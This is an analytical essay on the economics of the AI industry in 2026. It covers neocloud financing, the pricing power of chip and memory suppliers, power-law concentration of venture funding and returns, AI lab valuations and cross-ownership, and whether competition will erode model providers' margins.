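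These customers make it easier for neoclouds to borrow, because a bank will lend against a promise from Microsoft much more readily than against one from a startup. But Microsoft, Meta and Google also build their own data centers, and they can stop renting when they have enough capacity of their own. A neocloud that loses one of them has to find new customers for a large block of capacity at once, probably when other neoclouds are trying to do the same.

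Nebius has begun to broaden its customer base, signing its first multi-year agreements with Databricks, Datadog, Palantir and Snowflake. Neoclouds have also bought software companies. CoreWeave acquired Weights & Biases, whose tools track the training of models, and OpenPipe, which helps companies train AI agents. Nebius agreed to buy Tavily, which provides web search for agents. Customers who use such tools have more reason to stay than customers who only rent chips, and software needs far less equipment per dollar of revenue. However, these purchases are small compared with contracts worth tens of billions of dollars, and the neoclouds' main business is still renting out hardware.

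### Who gains when rents rise?

Chip rents rose over November as a whole, although the weekly figures are noisy. In the week to November 28, the B200's rental price rose by 4.7 percent, while the newer B300's fell by 5.7 percent to $10.85 an hour. The average price of using an AI model fell by 39 percent over the month, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Some of that fall probably came from customers switching to cheaper models. Even so, a lab that rents chips at short notice paid more for them while the market price of its product fell.

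Neoclouds receive only part of the benefit of higher rents, because they rented out much of their capacity earlier at fixed prices. Nebius's new contracts bring in nearly three times as much per megawatt as CoreWeave's average. Customers who signed long contracts before the increase keep the difference between their fixed price and the current rent. Those contracts also protect neoclouds if rents fall.

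A neocloud gains most when old contracts expire during a shortage, or when it has new capacity to sell. But the equipment for new capacity is expensive, and its supplier can raise prices too.

### Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers

Nvidia forecast $108 billion of sales for its third quarter. At its data-center margin of about 75 percent, it would earn around $81 billion of gross profit on those sales, more than twenty times CoreWeave's total revenue. Nvidia also has few factories to pay for, because other companies make its chips.

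Nvidia takes much less risk on each chip than the buyer does. If a neocloud expects a chip to last six years and it lasts four, the neocloud and its lenders bear the loss, and Nvidia keeps the full price. But Nvidia carries some of the industry's risk in other ways. It owns shares in CoreWeave, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay through April 2032 for capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion.

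TSMC makes Nvidia's processors and nearly all other leading-edge AI chips. A competitor would need tens of billions of dollars, several years to build a factory, and then enough experience to make complex chips with few defects. Customers can't quickly move a design to another manufacturer, because they have to adapt it to each manufacturer's process. TSMC's gross margin was about 60 percent in 2025, which is very high for a manufacturer that pays for its own factories.

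A supplier has pricing power when buyers need its product, can't get it elsewhere and can't wait. In a shortage, one missing component can delay an entire data center, so a buyer may be willing to pay far more for it than it cost to make. Even so, Nvidia and TSMC seem to charge less than their customers would pay. They leave some orders unfilled and decide who gets the available supply.

Nvidia has good commercial reasons to ration its chips rather than raise prices sharply. Google already makes an alternative, and a sharp price increase would persuade more customers to use it or design their own. Suppose each buyer takes one chip a year, which costs $25 to make and sells for $100, but buyers would pay $150 this year. Charging $150 would raise this year's profit per buyer from $75 to $125. If half the buyers then switched and the price fell back to $100, profit over three years would be $200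 per original buyer, compared with $225 without the increase. Nvidia also has a reason to reserve chips for neoclouds, because it would rather have many customers than a few hyperscalers strong enough to demand discounts.

TSMC's managers describe their pricing as strategic rather than opportunistic. A new factory has to stay busy for many years, so TSMC needs customers to keep bringing it new designs. Very high prices would give Nvidia and Apple a reason to help Samsung or Intel catch up.

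Neoclouds benefit from this restraint because, when rents rise faster than chip prices, whoever gets the chips keeps the difference. Nvidia could take much of that profit by raising its prices, so even a well-run neocloud's margin depends partly on what Nvidia decides to charge.

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor so that data can reach it quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large volumes. HBM takes about three times as much factory capacity as ordinary memory for the same amount of storage, so a factory that moves 30 percent of its capacity to HBM produces 20 percent less memory in total. This shift also makes ordinary memory scarcer.

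Ordinary memory is a standard product that buyers can get from any of the three companies. Its price can rise very quickly in a shortage, and it falls just as quickly afterward. Micron's annual results show what happened after two earlier booms:

| Micron's financial year | Revenue | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $30.4 billion | +$14.1 billion |
| 2020 | $21.4 billion | +$2.7 billion |
| 2022 | $30.8 billion | +$8.7 billion |
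| 2023 | $15.5 billion | –$5.8 billion |

SK Hynix's operating profit fell by 87 percent between 2018 and 2019. In a shortage, every manufacturer has a reason to expand, and their new factories can open at about the same time. Most of a factory's costs are fixed once it is built, so each company keeps producing even when prices are low.

HBM may be less volatile because manufacturers often agree on prices and quantities in advance, and each customer has to test the memory with its own processors. But all three memory makers can produce it, and a fall in AI spending would hit them all at once. High memory profits during this shortage are therefore weak evidence that these companies will keep a large share of AI's value. Nvidia and TSMC are in a stronger position because their customers have fewer alternatives, although both would sell much less if data-center construction slowed.

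### Growth compared with labs and hyperscalers

CoreWeave and Nebius are growing much faster than the largest clouds, but from a far smaller base. Anthropic's revenue a year ago can be worked out from its published quarterly growth rates, which put it at about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The latest comparable Amazon figures here are for the end of 2025:

| Company | Quarter | Revenue | Growth in a year | Revenue added |
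|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | Q3 2026 | $0.98 billion | 571% | $0.8 billion |
| CoreWeave | Q3 2026 | $3.66 billion | 168% | $2.3 billion |
| Anthropic | Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | about 1,100% | $15.6 billion |
| Amazon's cloud business | Q4 2025 | $35.6 billion | 24% | $6.8 billion |

Amazon's cloud grew far more slowly than CoreWeave but added about three times as much revenue. Anthropic was about the same size as CoreWeave a year ago and is now more than four times as large. That fits Exponential View's finding that labs are gaining share from hosting companies, though Anthropic pays much of its revenue to those companies for computing power.

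Hyperscalers also have a lasting advantage in the cost of money. They can pay for many data centers from the profits of their other businesses and borrow cheaply for the rest. CoreWeave expects to pay 7 to 7.5 percent on a new loan backed by customer contracts, about half the yield on its junk bonds, which are riskier debts without that backing. The difference is large enough to decide who makes money. In the earlier example, with rent at $45 for all six years:

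| How the owner pays for $100 of equipment | Profit over six years |
|---|---|
| Its own cash | $80 |
| Loan at 7.25% | $61 |
| Loan at 14.5% | $33 |

Musk claims that debt markets have almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. SpaceX would benefit if investors believed this, and CoreWeave's planned loan suggests he is exaggerating. But CoreWeave has said it won't issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at current yields. Dina reports that CoreWeave instead expects about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits over three months. Neoclouds can still raise money when a financially strong customer backs the contract, but that customer can then demand a lower rent.

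## How unequal are the returns among AI companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion in the first half of 2026, 43 percent of all venture capital invested worldwide, according to SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). Investors often say that startup returns follow a power law, which is a more specific claim than saying that they are very unequal. The sizes of AI funding rounds fit a power law closely. The evidence shows that revenue and market value are extremely unequal, but there are too few companies to show that either follows a power law.

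### How a power law works

In a power law, the chance that a company is larger than size x is:

P(size > x) = (m/x)^a

Here m is the minimum size, and the exponent a determines how quickly large companies become rare. If a is 1, half as many companies exceed $200 million as exceed $100 million. If a is 2, a quarter as many do.

The formula also gives the share of the total that the largest companies hold. The smallest company in the top fraction q has size m × q^(–1/a). For a above 1, the average size of all companies above any threshold is a/(a – 1) times the threshold, so the top group's average is q^(–1/a) times the overall average. Multiplying by q, the fraction of companies in the group, gives its share of the total:

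Top share = q^(1 – 1/a)

With a = 1.16, the top 1 percent hold 0.01^0.138, or about 53 percent. With a = 2, they hold 0.01^0.5, or 10 percent.

| Exponent a | Share held by top 20% | Share held by top 1% | Companies below the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | 89% | 71% | 94% |
| 1.16 | 80% | 53% | 90% |
| 1.4 | 63% | 27% | 83% |
| 2 | 45% | 10% | 75% |

When a is close to 1, the average is a poor guide to a typical company. With a = 1.16, the average is 7.25 times the minimum, and nine in ten companies fall below it. The average of a small sample is also unreliable. The top 0.01 percent of companies hold 28 percent of the total, and a sample of 100 companies will almost always miss them. If a is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average, and a sample's average tends to keep rising as the sample grows.

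A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve, can look very similar to a power law. It arises when companies grow or shrink by random percentages each year. It also produces a few giants, but extremely large companies are rarer than under a power law.

### Returns on venture investments

The investment firm Correlation Ventures analyzed 21,640 financings of US startups from 2004 to 2013. About 65 percent returned less than the money invested, and 0.4 percent returned more than 50 times as much. The table compares its results with a power law and a lognormal distribution chosen to fit them:

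| Return of more than | Actual share | Power law, a = 1.4 | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times the investment | 35.2% | 100% | 35.6% |
| 5 times | 9.9% | 10.6% | 9.6% |
| 10 times | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| 20 times | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| 50 times | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The power law and the lognormal both match the large returns well, but only the lognormal also matches the many investments that lost money. The power law predicts that about one investment in 16,000 will return more than 1,000 times its cost, while the lognormal predicts about one in 170,000. Even a sample of more than 20,000 is too small to show which prediction is right.

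Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds, found a similar imbalance in more than 7,000 investments made between 1985 and 2014. About 6 percent of those investments produced roughly 60 percent of the total returns. An investor who missed those few companies would have done badly even if they had chosen well among the rest.

Recent exits, the sales and stock-market listings that let investors cash out, have been even more lopsided. Two sales made up 81.2 percent of US exit value in the first quarter of 2026, according to the *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), a report by a research firm and the US venture capital association. The sales were SpaceX's $250 billion purchase of xAI and Google's purchase of Wiz, a cybersecurity company. xAI's investors received SpaceX shares instead of cash.

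SpaceX's own listing in June dominated exit value in the next quarter, which would otherwise have been close to the low levels of recent years (SiliconANGLE (2026)). PitchBook and NVCA's *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) describes the largest exits as the greatest example of the power law in venture capital. But a few giant exits could also come from a lognormal distribution.

### Funding rounds

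The best evidence for a power law in AI comes from funding rounds, because there are thousands of them. Stanford HAI counted 5,505 private AI investments in 2025, of which 5,181 had a known size. Adding up its size bands gives the number of rounds above each threshold:

| Round larger than | 2024 | 2025 | Power law for 2025, a = 1.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 378 | 717 | 717 |
| $100 million | 181 | 344 | 339 |
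| $500 million | 35 | 58 | 60 |
| $1 billion | 15 | 28 | 28 |

The power law fits the data very well. Extending it predicts two or three rounds above $10 billion in 2025, and there were at least two, OpenAI's $40 billion round and Anthropic's $13 billion round. Rounds below $50 million may follow a different pattern, which would not be visible in the data because they are all grouped in one band.

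The average round was $66.5 million, although at least 86 percent of rounds with a known size were smaller than $50 million. OpenAI's $40 billion round alone raised the average across more than 5,000 rounds by about 13 percent, from about $59 million.

Funding became more concentrated in 2025 even though more companies received it. The number of newly funded AI companies rose 71 percent to 3,499. In a late-2025 analysis, PitchBook's *AI Megadeals and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) found that the ten largest deals had taken 38.9 percent of all venture capital invested. Concentration then jumped in the first quarter of 2026. GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (2026) gives the largest US deals:

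| Company | Raised | Share of US venture capital |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $122 billion | 46% |
| Anthropic | $30 billion | 11% |
| xAI | $20 billion | 7% |
| Waymo (self-driving taxis) | $16 billion | 6% |
| Databricks (data software) | $7 billion | 3% |
| Everyone else | $72 billion | 27% |

The three labs together took 64 percent. GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records* (2026) reports that OpenAI's round alone was larger than the US total for any earlier quarter.

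In the first nine months of 2026, AI companies received 82.7 percent of the $515.8 billion invested in US startups, while the number of venture deals fell by 23 percent (Dominguez, 2026, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*). AI's worldwide share in the third quarter was lower, at almost two-thirds (International Business Times, 2026, *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding*). The two figures cover different places and periods, and funding should also look less concentrated in a quarter without a $100 billion round.

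These totals measure where investors put their money, not where they earn it. If OpenAI raises $122 billion and spends it all on unsuccessful models, it still accounts for 46 percent of the quarter's funding.

### Revenue and market value

In December 2025, Tully and colleagues counted at least 50 AI products with revenue above $100 million a year and at least 10 above $1 billion. If revenue follows a power law, these counts imply an exponent of about 0.7 (10^0.7 ≈ 5), which would make revenue even more unequal than funding. The same power law predicts two products above $10 billion. This is close to the actual figures at the time, when OpenAI as a whole had a run rate of about $20 billion and Anthropic about $9 billion. The test is rough because both counts are minimums and cover products rather than companies.

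Company revenue in late 2026 looks less like a smooth power law. Anthropic's run rate is $81 billion and OpenAI's is $50 billion. Databricks had a run rate of $5.4 billion in February, mostly from data software. Cognition, the largest independent application company with a recent published figure, is at $1.4 billion. Under a power law with an exponent near 1, the second-largest company is typically about 1.5 times the size of the third, but OpenAI is more than nine times the size of Databricks. Google and Microsoft might fill part of this gap, but neither publishes comparable figures for its own AI products.

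A handful of companies is too small a sample to determine how unequal the returns are. The margin of error for a power-law exponent a estimated from n companies is roughly ±2a/√n. With ten companies and an estimate of 1.16, the true exponent could be between about 0.4 and 1.9, and the top 1 percent of companies could hold between 12 percent and nearly all of the total.

Market values are just as uneven. In June 2026, PitchBook and NVCA listed Anthropic at $965 billion, OpenAI at $852 billion and the payments company Stripe, the next largest, at $159 billion. They estimated that the ten largest private startups after the giants would be worth $843 billion if they went public at prices 40 percent above their latest valuations. That implies the ten were last valued at about $600 billion combined, less than either Anthropic or OpenAI alone.

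The gap may be wider still, because many smaller startups' valuations are out of date. The *Q4 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) found that 41 percent of US unicorns, private startups valued at $1 billion or more, last raised money in 2022 or earlier. Some would probably be valued much lower today.

### How investors value the labs

Labs' valuations depend on expected profits as well as current sales, so their ranking can differ from the ranking by revenue. The February 2026 figures come from Rolfes (2026), in *Ranking the AI Giants*, a PitchBook report:

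| Company | Valuation in February | Multiple of revenue | Valuation in November | Multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $840 billion | 42 | $1.25 trillion | 25 |
| Anthropic | $380 billion | 27 | $1.5 trillion | 19 |
| xAI | $250 billion | 78 | part of SpaceX | |
| Databricks | $134 billion | 25 | | |
| Safe Superintelligence | $32 billion | no revenue | | |

OpenAI's November multiple would fall to about 18 if OpenAI counted revenue by Anthropic's method. Anthropic's multiple is based on its listing price of $83, and its shares have since risen. xAI's multiple includes revenue from the social network X. Rolfes puts it at about 500 if only sales of access to xAI's Grok models are counted.

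OpenAI's valuation comes from a private funding round. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the round could grow by another $9 billion and that OpenAI plans to list in 2027. OpenAI first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*).

Anthropic's listing was the largest in history, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News. Anthropic raised about $119.5 billion including a private sale of shares at the same price, more than the $81.3 billion reported on the first day (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*).

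Anthropic's stock fell to $73.85 the week after the listing, then closed at $106.45 on November 30 (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*). The company's market value rose from roughly $1.3 trillion to $1.9 trillion in about a week.

### Products, capital and expectations

Better products account for much of the labs' recent rise in value. Between February and November, Anthropic's valuation rose about fourfold, while its revenue run rate rose almost sixfold. OpenAI's valuation rose by half while its revenue rose 2.5-fold. If investors' enthusiasm had been the main cause, the ratio of valuation to revenue would have risen, but it fell at both companies. Most of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, so they had little reason to pay more unless they found the models useful.

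Money also separates the labs from most startups, because a company that can't pay for computing power can't train a leading model. But among companies that can raise enough, more money doesn't guarantee more revenue. By June 2026, OpenAI had raised $181.9 billion and Anthropic $124.3 billion by PitchBook and NVCA's count, yet Anthropic had the higher revenue run rate. Another count puts Anthropic's total at $141 billion, still well below OpenAI's. In a separate note that month, Rolfes estimated that Anthropic had 37 cents of annual revenue for every dollar raised, OpenAI 16 cents and xAI 7 cents.

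A high valuation can also help a lab achieve the sales that investors expect. A lab that raises $30 billion gives up 8 percent of the company if investors value it at $380 billion after the investment, but 30 percent if they value it at $100 billion. A highly valued lab can therefore buy more computing power for the same share of the company, and the resulting model may bring in those sales.

Investors' expectations were enough to value Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion when it had no revenue. However, there are limits to what investors will pay. OpenAI had to accept a lower valuation than it wanted, and Anthropic listed well below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion.

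These causes reinforce each other, so it isn't possible to say what share of the inequality each explains. A good model attracts money, and the money pays for the next model. The clearest evidence that expectations have their own effect comes from short periods, such as the week Anthropic's share price rose 44 percent, when its products and bank balance can't have improved that much.

### Who owns the labs

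Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, gives the stakes from Anthropic's final prospectus. OpenAI publishes less, so its column contains estimates based on what each company invested:

| Owner | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6%, worth $161 billion at $83 a share | about 6%, from a $50 billion investment |
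| Google | 13.4%, worth $147 billion | none known |
| Microsoft | a share of the $26 billion private sale | about 23% |
| Nvidia | at least 0.9%, from $10 billion of the private sale | at least 3.5%, from a $30 billion investment |

Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the lab's restructuring in October 2025. If Microsoft has bought none of the new shares sold since then, its stake would now be about 23 percent, worth roughly $290 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation.

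Amazon also holds notes that it can exchange for Anthropic shares, which would greatly increase its stake, to 23.6 percent, and add about $128 billion at the listing price. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), the notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share. At $83 a share, Amazon's new shares would be worth about 40 or 16 times the conversion price.

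Anthropic's rising value already appears in its investors' accounts. According to Lichtenberg, Amazon's private investments gained $62.9 billion between January and September 2026, mostly because of its Anthropic stock. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has reported an unrealized gain of $117 billion on its stake. The companies would have to sell shares to turn these estimated gains into cash.

Amazon and Google profit from their Anthropic stock, but it carries no votes until they sell it. Anthropic's seven founders own 12.6 percent of the shares and have 50.1 percent of the votes (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic IPO*). Amazon and Google still have influence as suppliers and resellers. Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon through April 2036, and the share of Anthropic's revenue that came through cloud marketplaces rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in the first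 nine months of 2026.

A cloud company that owns part of a lab still benefits from charging it more. If Amazon raises Anthropic's computing bill by $100, it collects that amount and loses only $14.60 through its 14.6 percent share of Anthropic's profit. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud partners may put their own computing needs, or those of rival labs they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these investments as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

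Cross-ownership concentrates gains among companies. Amazon and Nvidia profit whether customers choose Claude or ChatGPT, and Google recovers part of what it loses when customers choose Claude over Gemini. Cross-ownership also spreads gains among people, because millions of savers own Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia shares through pension and index funds. A fund that owns 1 percent of Amazon indirectly owns about 0.15 percent of Anthropic. Before November, this indirect ownership was the only way most savers could benefit from Anthropic's growth.

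### Fast growth with poor returns

A high valuation is a forecast of profit, so investors can lose money on a very fast-growing company if they expected it to grow even faster. Someone who buys a company with $50 billion in revenue at 20 times revenue pays $1 trillion. If revenue triples but investors will then pay only 5 times revenue, the company is worth $750 billion, a loss of 25 percent.

In June, Rolfes calculated what Anthropic would have to earn to justify a valuation of $965 billion. He assumed that investors want a return of 12 percent a year and that profits grow by 3 percent a year after 2030. On those assumptions, the company would need $120–135 billion of free cash flow in 2030. For example, $130 billion divided by 9 percent (12 – 3) gives a value of about $1.44 trillion in 2030, or about $920 billion when discounted back four years. If Anthropic keeps 30 to 35 percent of its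 revenue as free cash flow, it would need roughly $345–450 billion of revenue that year.

| Scenario | Revenue in 2030 | Value in June 2026 | Compared with $965 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | $150–200 billion | $180–290 billion | 70–81% lower |
| Base | $250–350 billion | $550–875 billion | 9–43% lower |
| Bull | $400–500 billion | $1.15–1.65 trillion | 21–70% higher |

In the bear case, Anthropic's revenue at least triples from its June level, but its gross margin stays below 35 percent and investors lose most of their money. The results depend heavily on Rolfes's assumptions, and he wrote before Anthropic published its accounts. But the results show how much growth the June valuation already included. The listing price was 55 percent higher, so on the same assumptions it would require about $540–700 billion of revenue in 2030, roughly seven to nine times the October run rate.

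Returns also depend on when an investor bought. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and holds shares and notes worth about $289 billion at the listing price, some 16 times as much. By November 30, investors who bought shares in the listing at $83 had gained 28 percent, while those who bought when trading opened at $111.50 had lost about 5 percent.

Past listings give new shareholders little reason to expect quick gains. According to SiliconANGLE, only three of the ten largest US technology listings, excluding SpaceX and the AI chip company Cerebras, traded higher a year later. Cerebras opened at more than double its offer price and then fell below it.

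## Will competition leave the labs without profits?

Labs have so far kept large margins on serving customers, even though the price of any given level of capability has fallen by half or more each year. Competition has mostly made each model obsolete within months, while its price stayed well above the cost of running it. A lab can therefore earn a lot on every token and still not recover the cost of developing a model before it is replaced.

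### The commodity argument

A commodity is a product that buyers treat as the same whoever sells it, such as wheat or copper, so sellers can compete only on price. Narayanan and Kapur argued in *Up the Stack* (July 2026) that access to AI models is nearly a commodity. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google perform similarly, and customers can see this from hundreds of public benchmarks. The three labs have similar costs because new training methods spread quickly. They can all serve customers anywhere, whereas a railway often had a local monopoly. They would find it hard to agree on high prices while cheaper models are available. Customers can also switch labs easily with routing tools that send requests to any company's model.

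The economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo had reached a similar conclusion in May in *Three theses on AI value capture*. They see the labs as caught between customers who can switch by changing a setting and suppliers, such as TSMC, that have almost no competitors. A company gains nothing when other companies use the same model, whereas Facebook keeps its users because their friends use it too. Open-weight models also limit what the labs can charge, because many customers would move to them if every frontier lab raised its prices.

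Even a profitable lab may not keep its profit, because it has to pay for the next model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate that training a frontier model has become about 2.4 times as expensive every year since 2016. They compare the labs to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI spent its scanner revenue trying to stay ahead of competitors and needed a rescue by 1980.

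Both pairs of writers expect AI to be enormously valuable but think customers will keep most of the value. Narayanan and Kapur add that labs can still avoid this by selling applications, which customers find harder to replace than models.

### What two labs can charge

Suppose two labs have identical models. Each lab spent $3 billion on training, pays $2 to serve a million tokens, and charges $6 for them. If one lab cut its price to $5.90, it would win all the customers until the other cut to $5.80, and the cuts would continue until the price reached $2. At that price neither lab recovers any of its $3 billion, however many tokens it sells. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because two competitors are enough to remove all the profit.

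The labs would keep selling at $2, the cost of serving, because stopping wouldn't recover what they spent on training. But a lab that expected to charge only $2 would have no commercial reason to train another model. Prices can't stay that low for long unless progress slows, someone subsidizes training or some labs leave the market.

The result changes if users will pay $3 more per million tokens for one lab's model than for its competitor's. The competitor can't go below $2 without losing money, so the better lab can charge up to $5. At that price, it needs to sell 1,000 trillion tokens to recover its $3 billion. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, the model marketplace, handled 164 trillion tokens a week in October 2026. A lab with that much traffic would break even in about six weeks. If a competitor matched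 its model after three weeks, the lab would recover only about half the cost.

Limited capacity also keeps prices up, even when the models are identical. Suppose customers want 100 million tokens a day at $2 per million, and 10 million fewer for every $1 increase in price. If two labs have only enough chips to serve 30 million each, the price rises to $6, where customers want exactly the 60 million tokens the labs can supply. Neither lab gains from charging less, because it is already selling all it can.

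| Situation | Price per million tokens | Left after serving costs |
|---|---|---|
| Identical models, ample capacity | $2 | $0 |
| One model worth $3 more to users | up to $5 | up to $3 |
| Identical models, capacity for 60 million tokens | $6 | $4 |

Building more data centers lowers the price, but it falls to $2 only if each lab could serve all 100 million tokens alone. If one lab could serve only 70 million, the other could charge the remaining customers more than $2.

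The labs don't necessarily keep the extra money from a shortage, because they rent most of their computing power. If customers kept paying $6 per million tokens while higher rents raised the cost of serving them from $2 to $5, the labs would keep $1 instead of $4. A shortage can also hurt a lab, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity.

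### Falling prices and short-lived models

Prices for models of the same quality have fallen quickly. The price index for language models in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 51 percent a year. Zhang and colleagues adjusted prices on OpenRouter for capability, speed and other features, and found that they fell by 71 percent a year.

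Labs rarely cut the price of a model they already sell. In Zhang and colleagues' data, list prices changed in only 3.5 percent of weeks. The price of existing models, weighted by use, rose by about 11 percent a year because two popular models came off promotional prices. The price of a given level of capability still fell, because new models offered more for the same money.

Open-weight models behave more like commodities because many hosting companies sell access to the same model. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) tracked prices on OpenRouter. Weighted by use, open-weight prices changed in 10.5 percent of weeks, compared with 0.9 percent for models that only their developers and chosen partners can serve.

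A lab that doesn't cut the price of an old model loses its customers to newer models. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of OpenRouter revenue halves within 12 weeks of its initial launch period and falls by 96 percent in a year. Competitors' newer models take about four-fifths of the lost share. This fits Mowshowitz's explanation for Anthropic's weak third quarter, which was that users found other labs' new models relatively better.

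Market growth has offset much of the effect of this loss of share on revenue. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year, so a model still on sale at the end of that year earned only about 8 percent less than before. If the market stopped growing, the same loss of share would eliminate nearly all of a model's revenue.

The lead also passes between companies. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point in 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues. The ten most popular models that December had held only 20 percent of the market four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier. Three years ago, two developers offered the best performance available at some price, according to the OECD. In April 2026, eight did. A model usually remains the best at its price for only a few months.

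### How easily do customers switch?

Customers can change models, but most don't divide their work between several at once. Demirer and colleagues also found that, among companies buying models through Microsoft's cloud, the share using more than one model rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 50 percent in mid-2025. However, most of the companies that used several still sent more than 90 percent of their work to one. They seem to try alternatives and then settle on a favorite, so labs compete more for a customer's whole account than for each request.

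Customers respond to price changes much less than the commodity argument implies. If models were perfect substitutes, a tiny price cut would win nearly every customer. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a hosting company cuts its price for a model by 10 percent, use of the model there rises by only slightly more than 10 percent in the short run. This is true even when another company hosts the same model, perhaps because hosts also differ in speed and reliability. The response is probably stronger over several months, once customers have had time to test the alternatives.

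A standard formula connects this response to the margin that a profit-maximizing seller would choose:

(price – cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ e

Here e is the percentage of sales a company loses when it raises its price by 1 percent. The best margin is 50 percent if e is 2 and 10 percent if e is 10. In the Bertrand case, e is infinite and the margin is zero. An e of 1.1 would imply a margin of 91 percent, which is implausibly high for most sellers of AI. These sellers probably expect customers to react more strongly over time than these short-run estimates show.

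OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who chose a service designed for switching, so they probably leave a lab more quickly than a large company would. Still, the evidence from both marketplaces strongly suggests that customers don't see models as identical.

### A 22-fold price gap

Garicano and Saa-Requejo support their argument about open-weight models by comparing prices. MiniMax M2.5, which they describe as the most used Chinese model, costs $1.15 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 costs $25.

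That gap is better evidence that customers see the models as different, since nobody would pay 22 times as much for the same product. The cheap model limits the price of the expensive one, but the limit is $1.15 plus whatever the difference in quality is worth to the customer. For customers who buy Opus at list price, that difference is apparently worth at least $23.85 per million output tokens.

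In 2025, open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores but accounted for less than 30 percent of tokens on OpenRouter, according to Demirer and colleagues. Benchmarks evidently miss some of what customers pay for, such as reliability on long tasks.

Output prices are a poor guide to the total bill, however. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), in *AI Value Capture*, a SemiAnalysis report, describe how their own coding agents use Claude Opus 4.7. The agents read about 300 tokens for every token they write. More than 90 percent of what they read is text the model has already processed, which costs $0.50 per million tokens instead of the usual $5. With exactly 90 percent reused text, the average price per million tokens is:

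(270 × $0.50 + 30 × $5 + 1 × $25) ÷ 301 ≈ $1.03

Nishball and colleagues put their actual average price for Opus at $0.99. A cheaper model's average price would also be below its output price, so Opus remains more expensive, but customers' bills may differ by much less or much more than 22-fold.

Anthropic's prices show some competitive pressure. Opus 4.1 cost $75 per million output tokens in August 2025, and Opus 4.5 cost $25 that November. The current Opus 5.5 costs $20. But Anthropic also sells Fable 5.1 for more demanding work at $50, according to Sacra. The lab lowers its price for a given level of capability as competitors reach it, and charges more for capability they can't yet match.

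### Why margins rose while prices fell

A lab's margin can rise while its prices fall if its costs fall faster. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38 percent to more than 70 percent between the start of 2026 and May. By that estimate, the cost of serving customers fell from $62 to less than $30 per $100 of revenue.

They attribute most of the improvement to newer chips and better software. In one test of an open-weight model, three software improvements raised an Nvidia B300 chip's output from about 1,000 tokens a second to about 14,000. Suppose a lab charges $15 for a million tokens that cost $9 to produce, a margin of 40 percent. If it cuts the price to $5 while the cost falls to $1.50, its margin rises to 70 percent. Anthropic's customers also moved from its Sonnet models to the more expensive Opus.

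Nishball and colleagues expect margins to keep rising. They argue that open-weight models remain noticeably worse for professional work and that no lab has enough computing power to serve the whole market. Both conditions keep the price above cost in the two-lab example. Narayanan and Kapur agree that computing power is scarce but expect new data centers and more efficient software to end the shortage.

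SemiAnalysis sells the financial model behind its margin estimate, and made the estimate before Anthropic published any accounts. In June, PitchBook (2026) calculated a much lower gross margin, about 44 percent, for the second quarter.

The accounts support the higher estimate. All of Anthropic's computing, including training, cost 48 percent of second-quarter revenue, so its margin counting only the computing used to serve customers must have been above 52 percent. Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion for the direct cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026 implies a margin of about 85 percent. That figure may leave out some costs, such as the cut cloud companies take when they resell Claude, but a margin of around 70 percent is plausible.

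Tully reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of total computing spending also rose, from about $0.70 in the fourth quarter of 2025 to more than $2 in the second quarter of 2026. This ratio doesn't measure margin, because it includes the cost of training, and it would also rise if a lab trained less.

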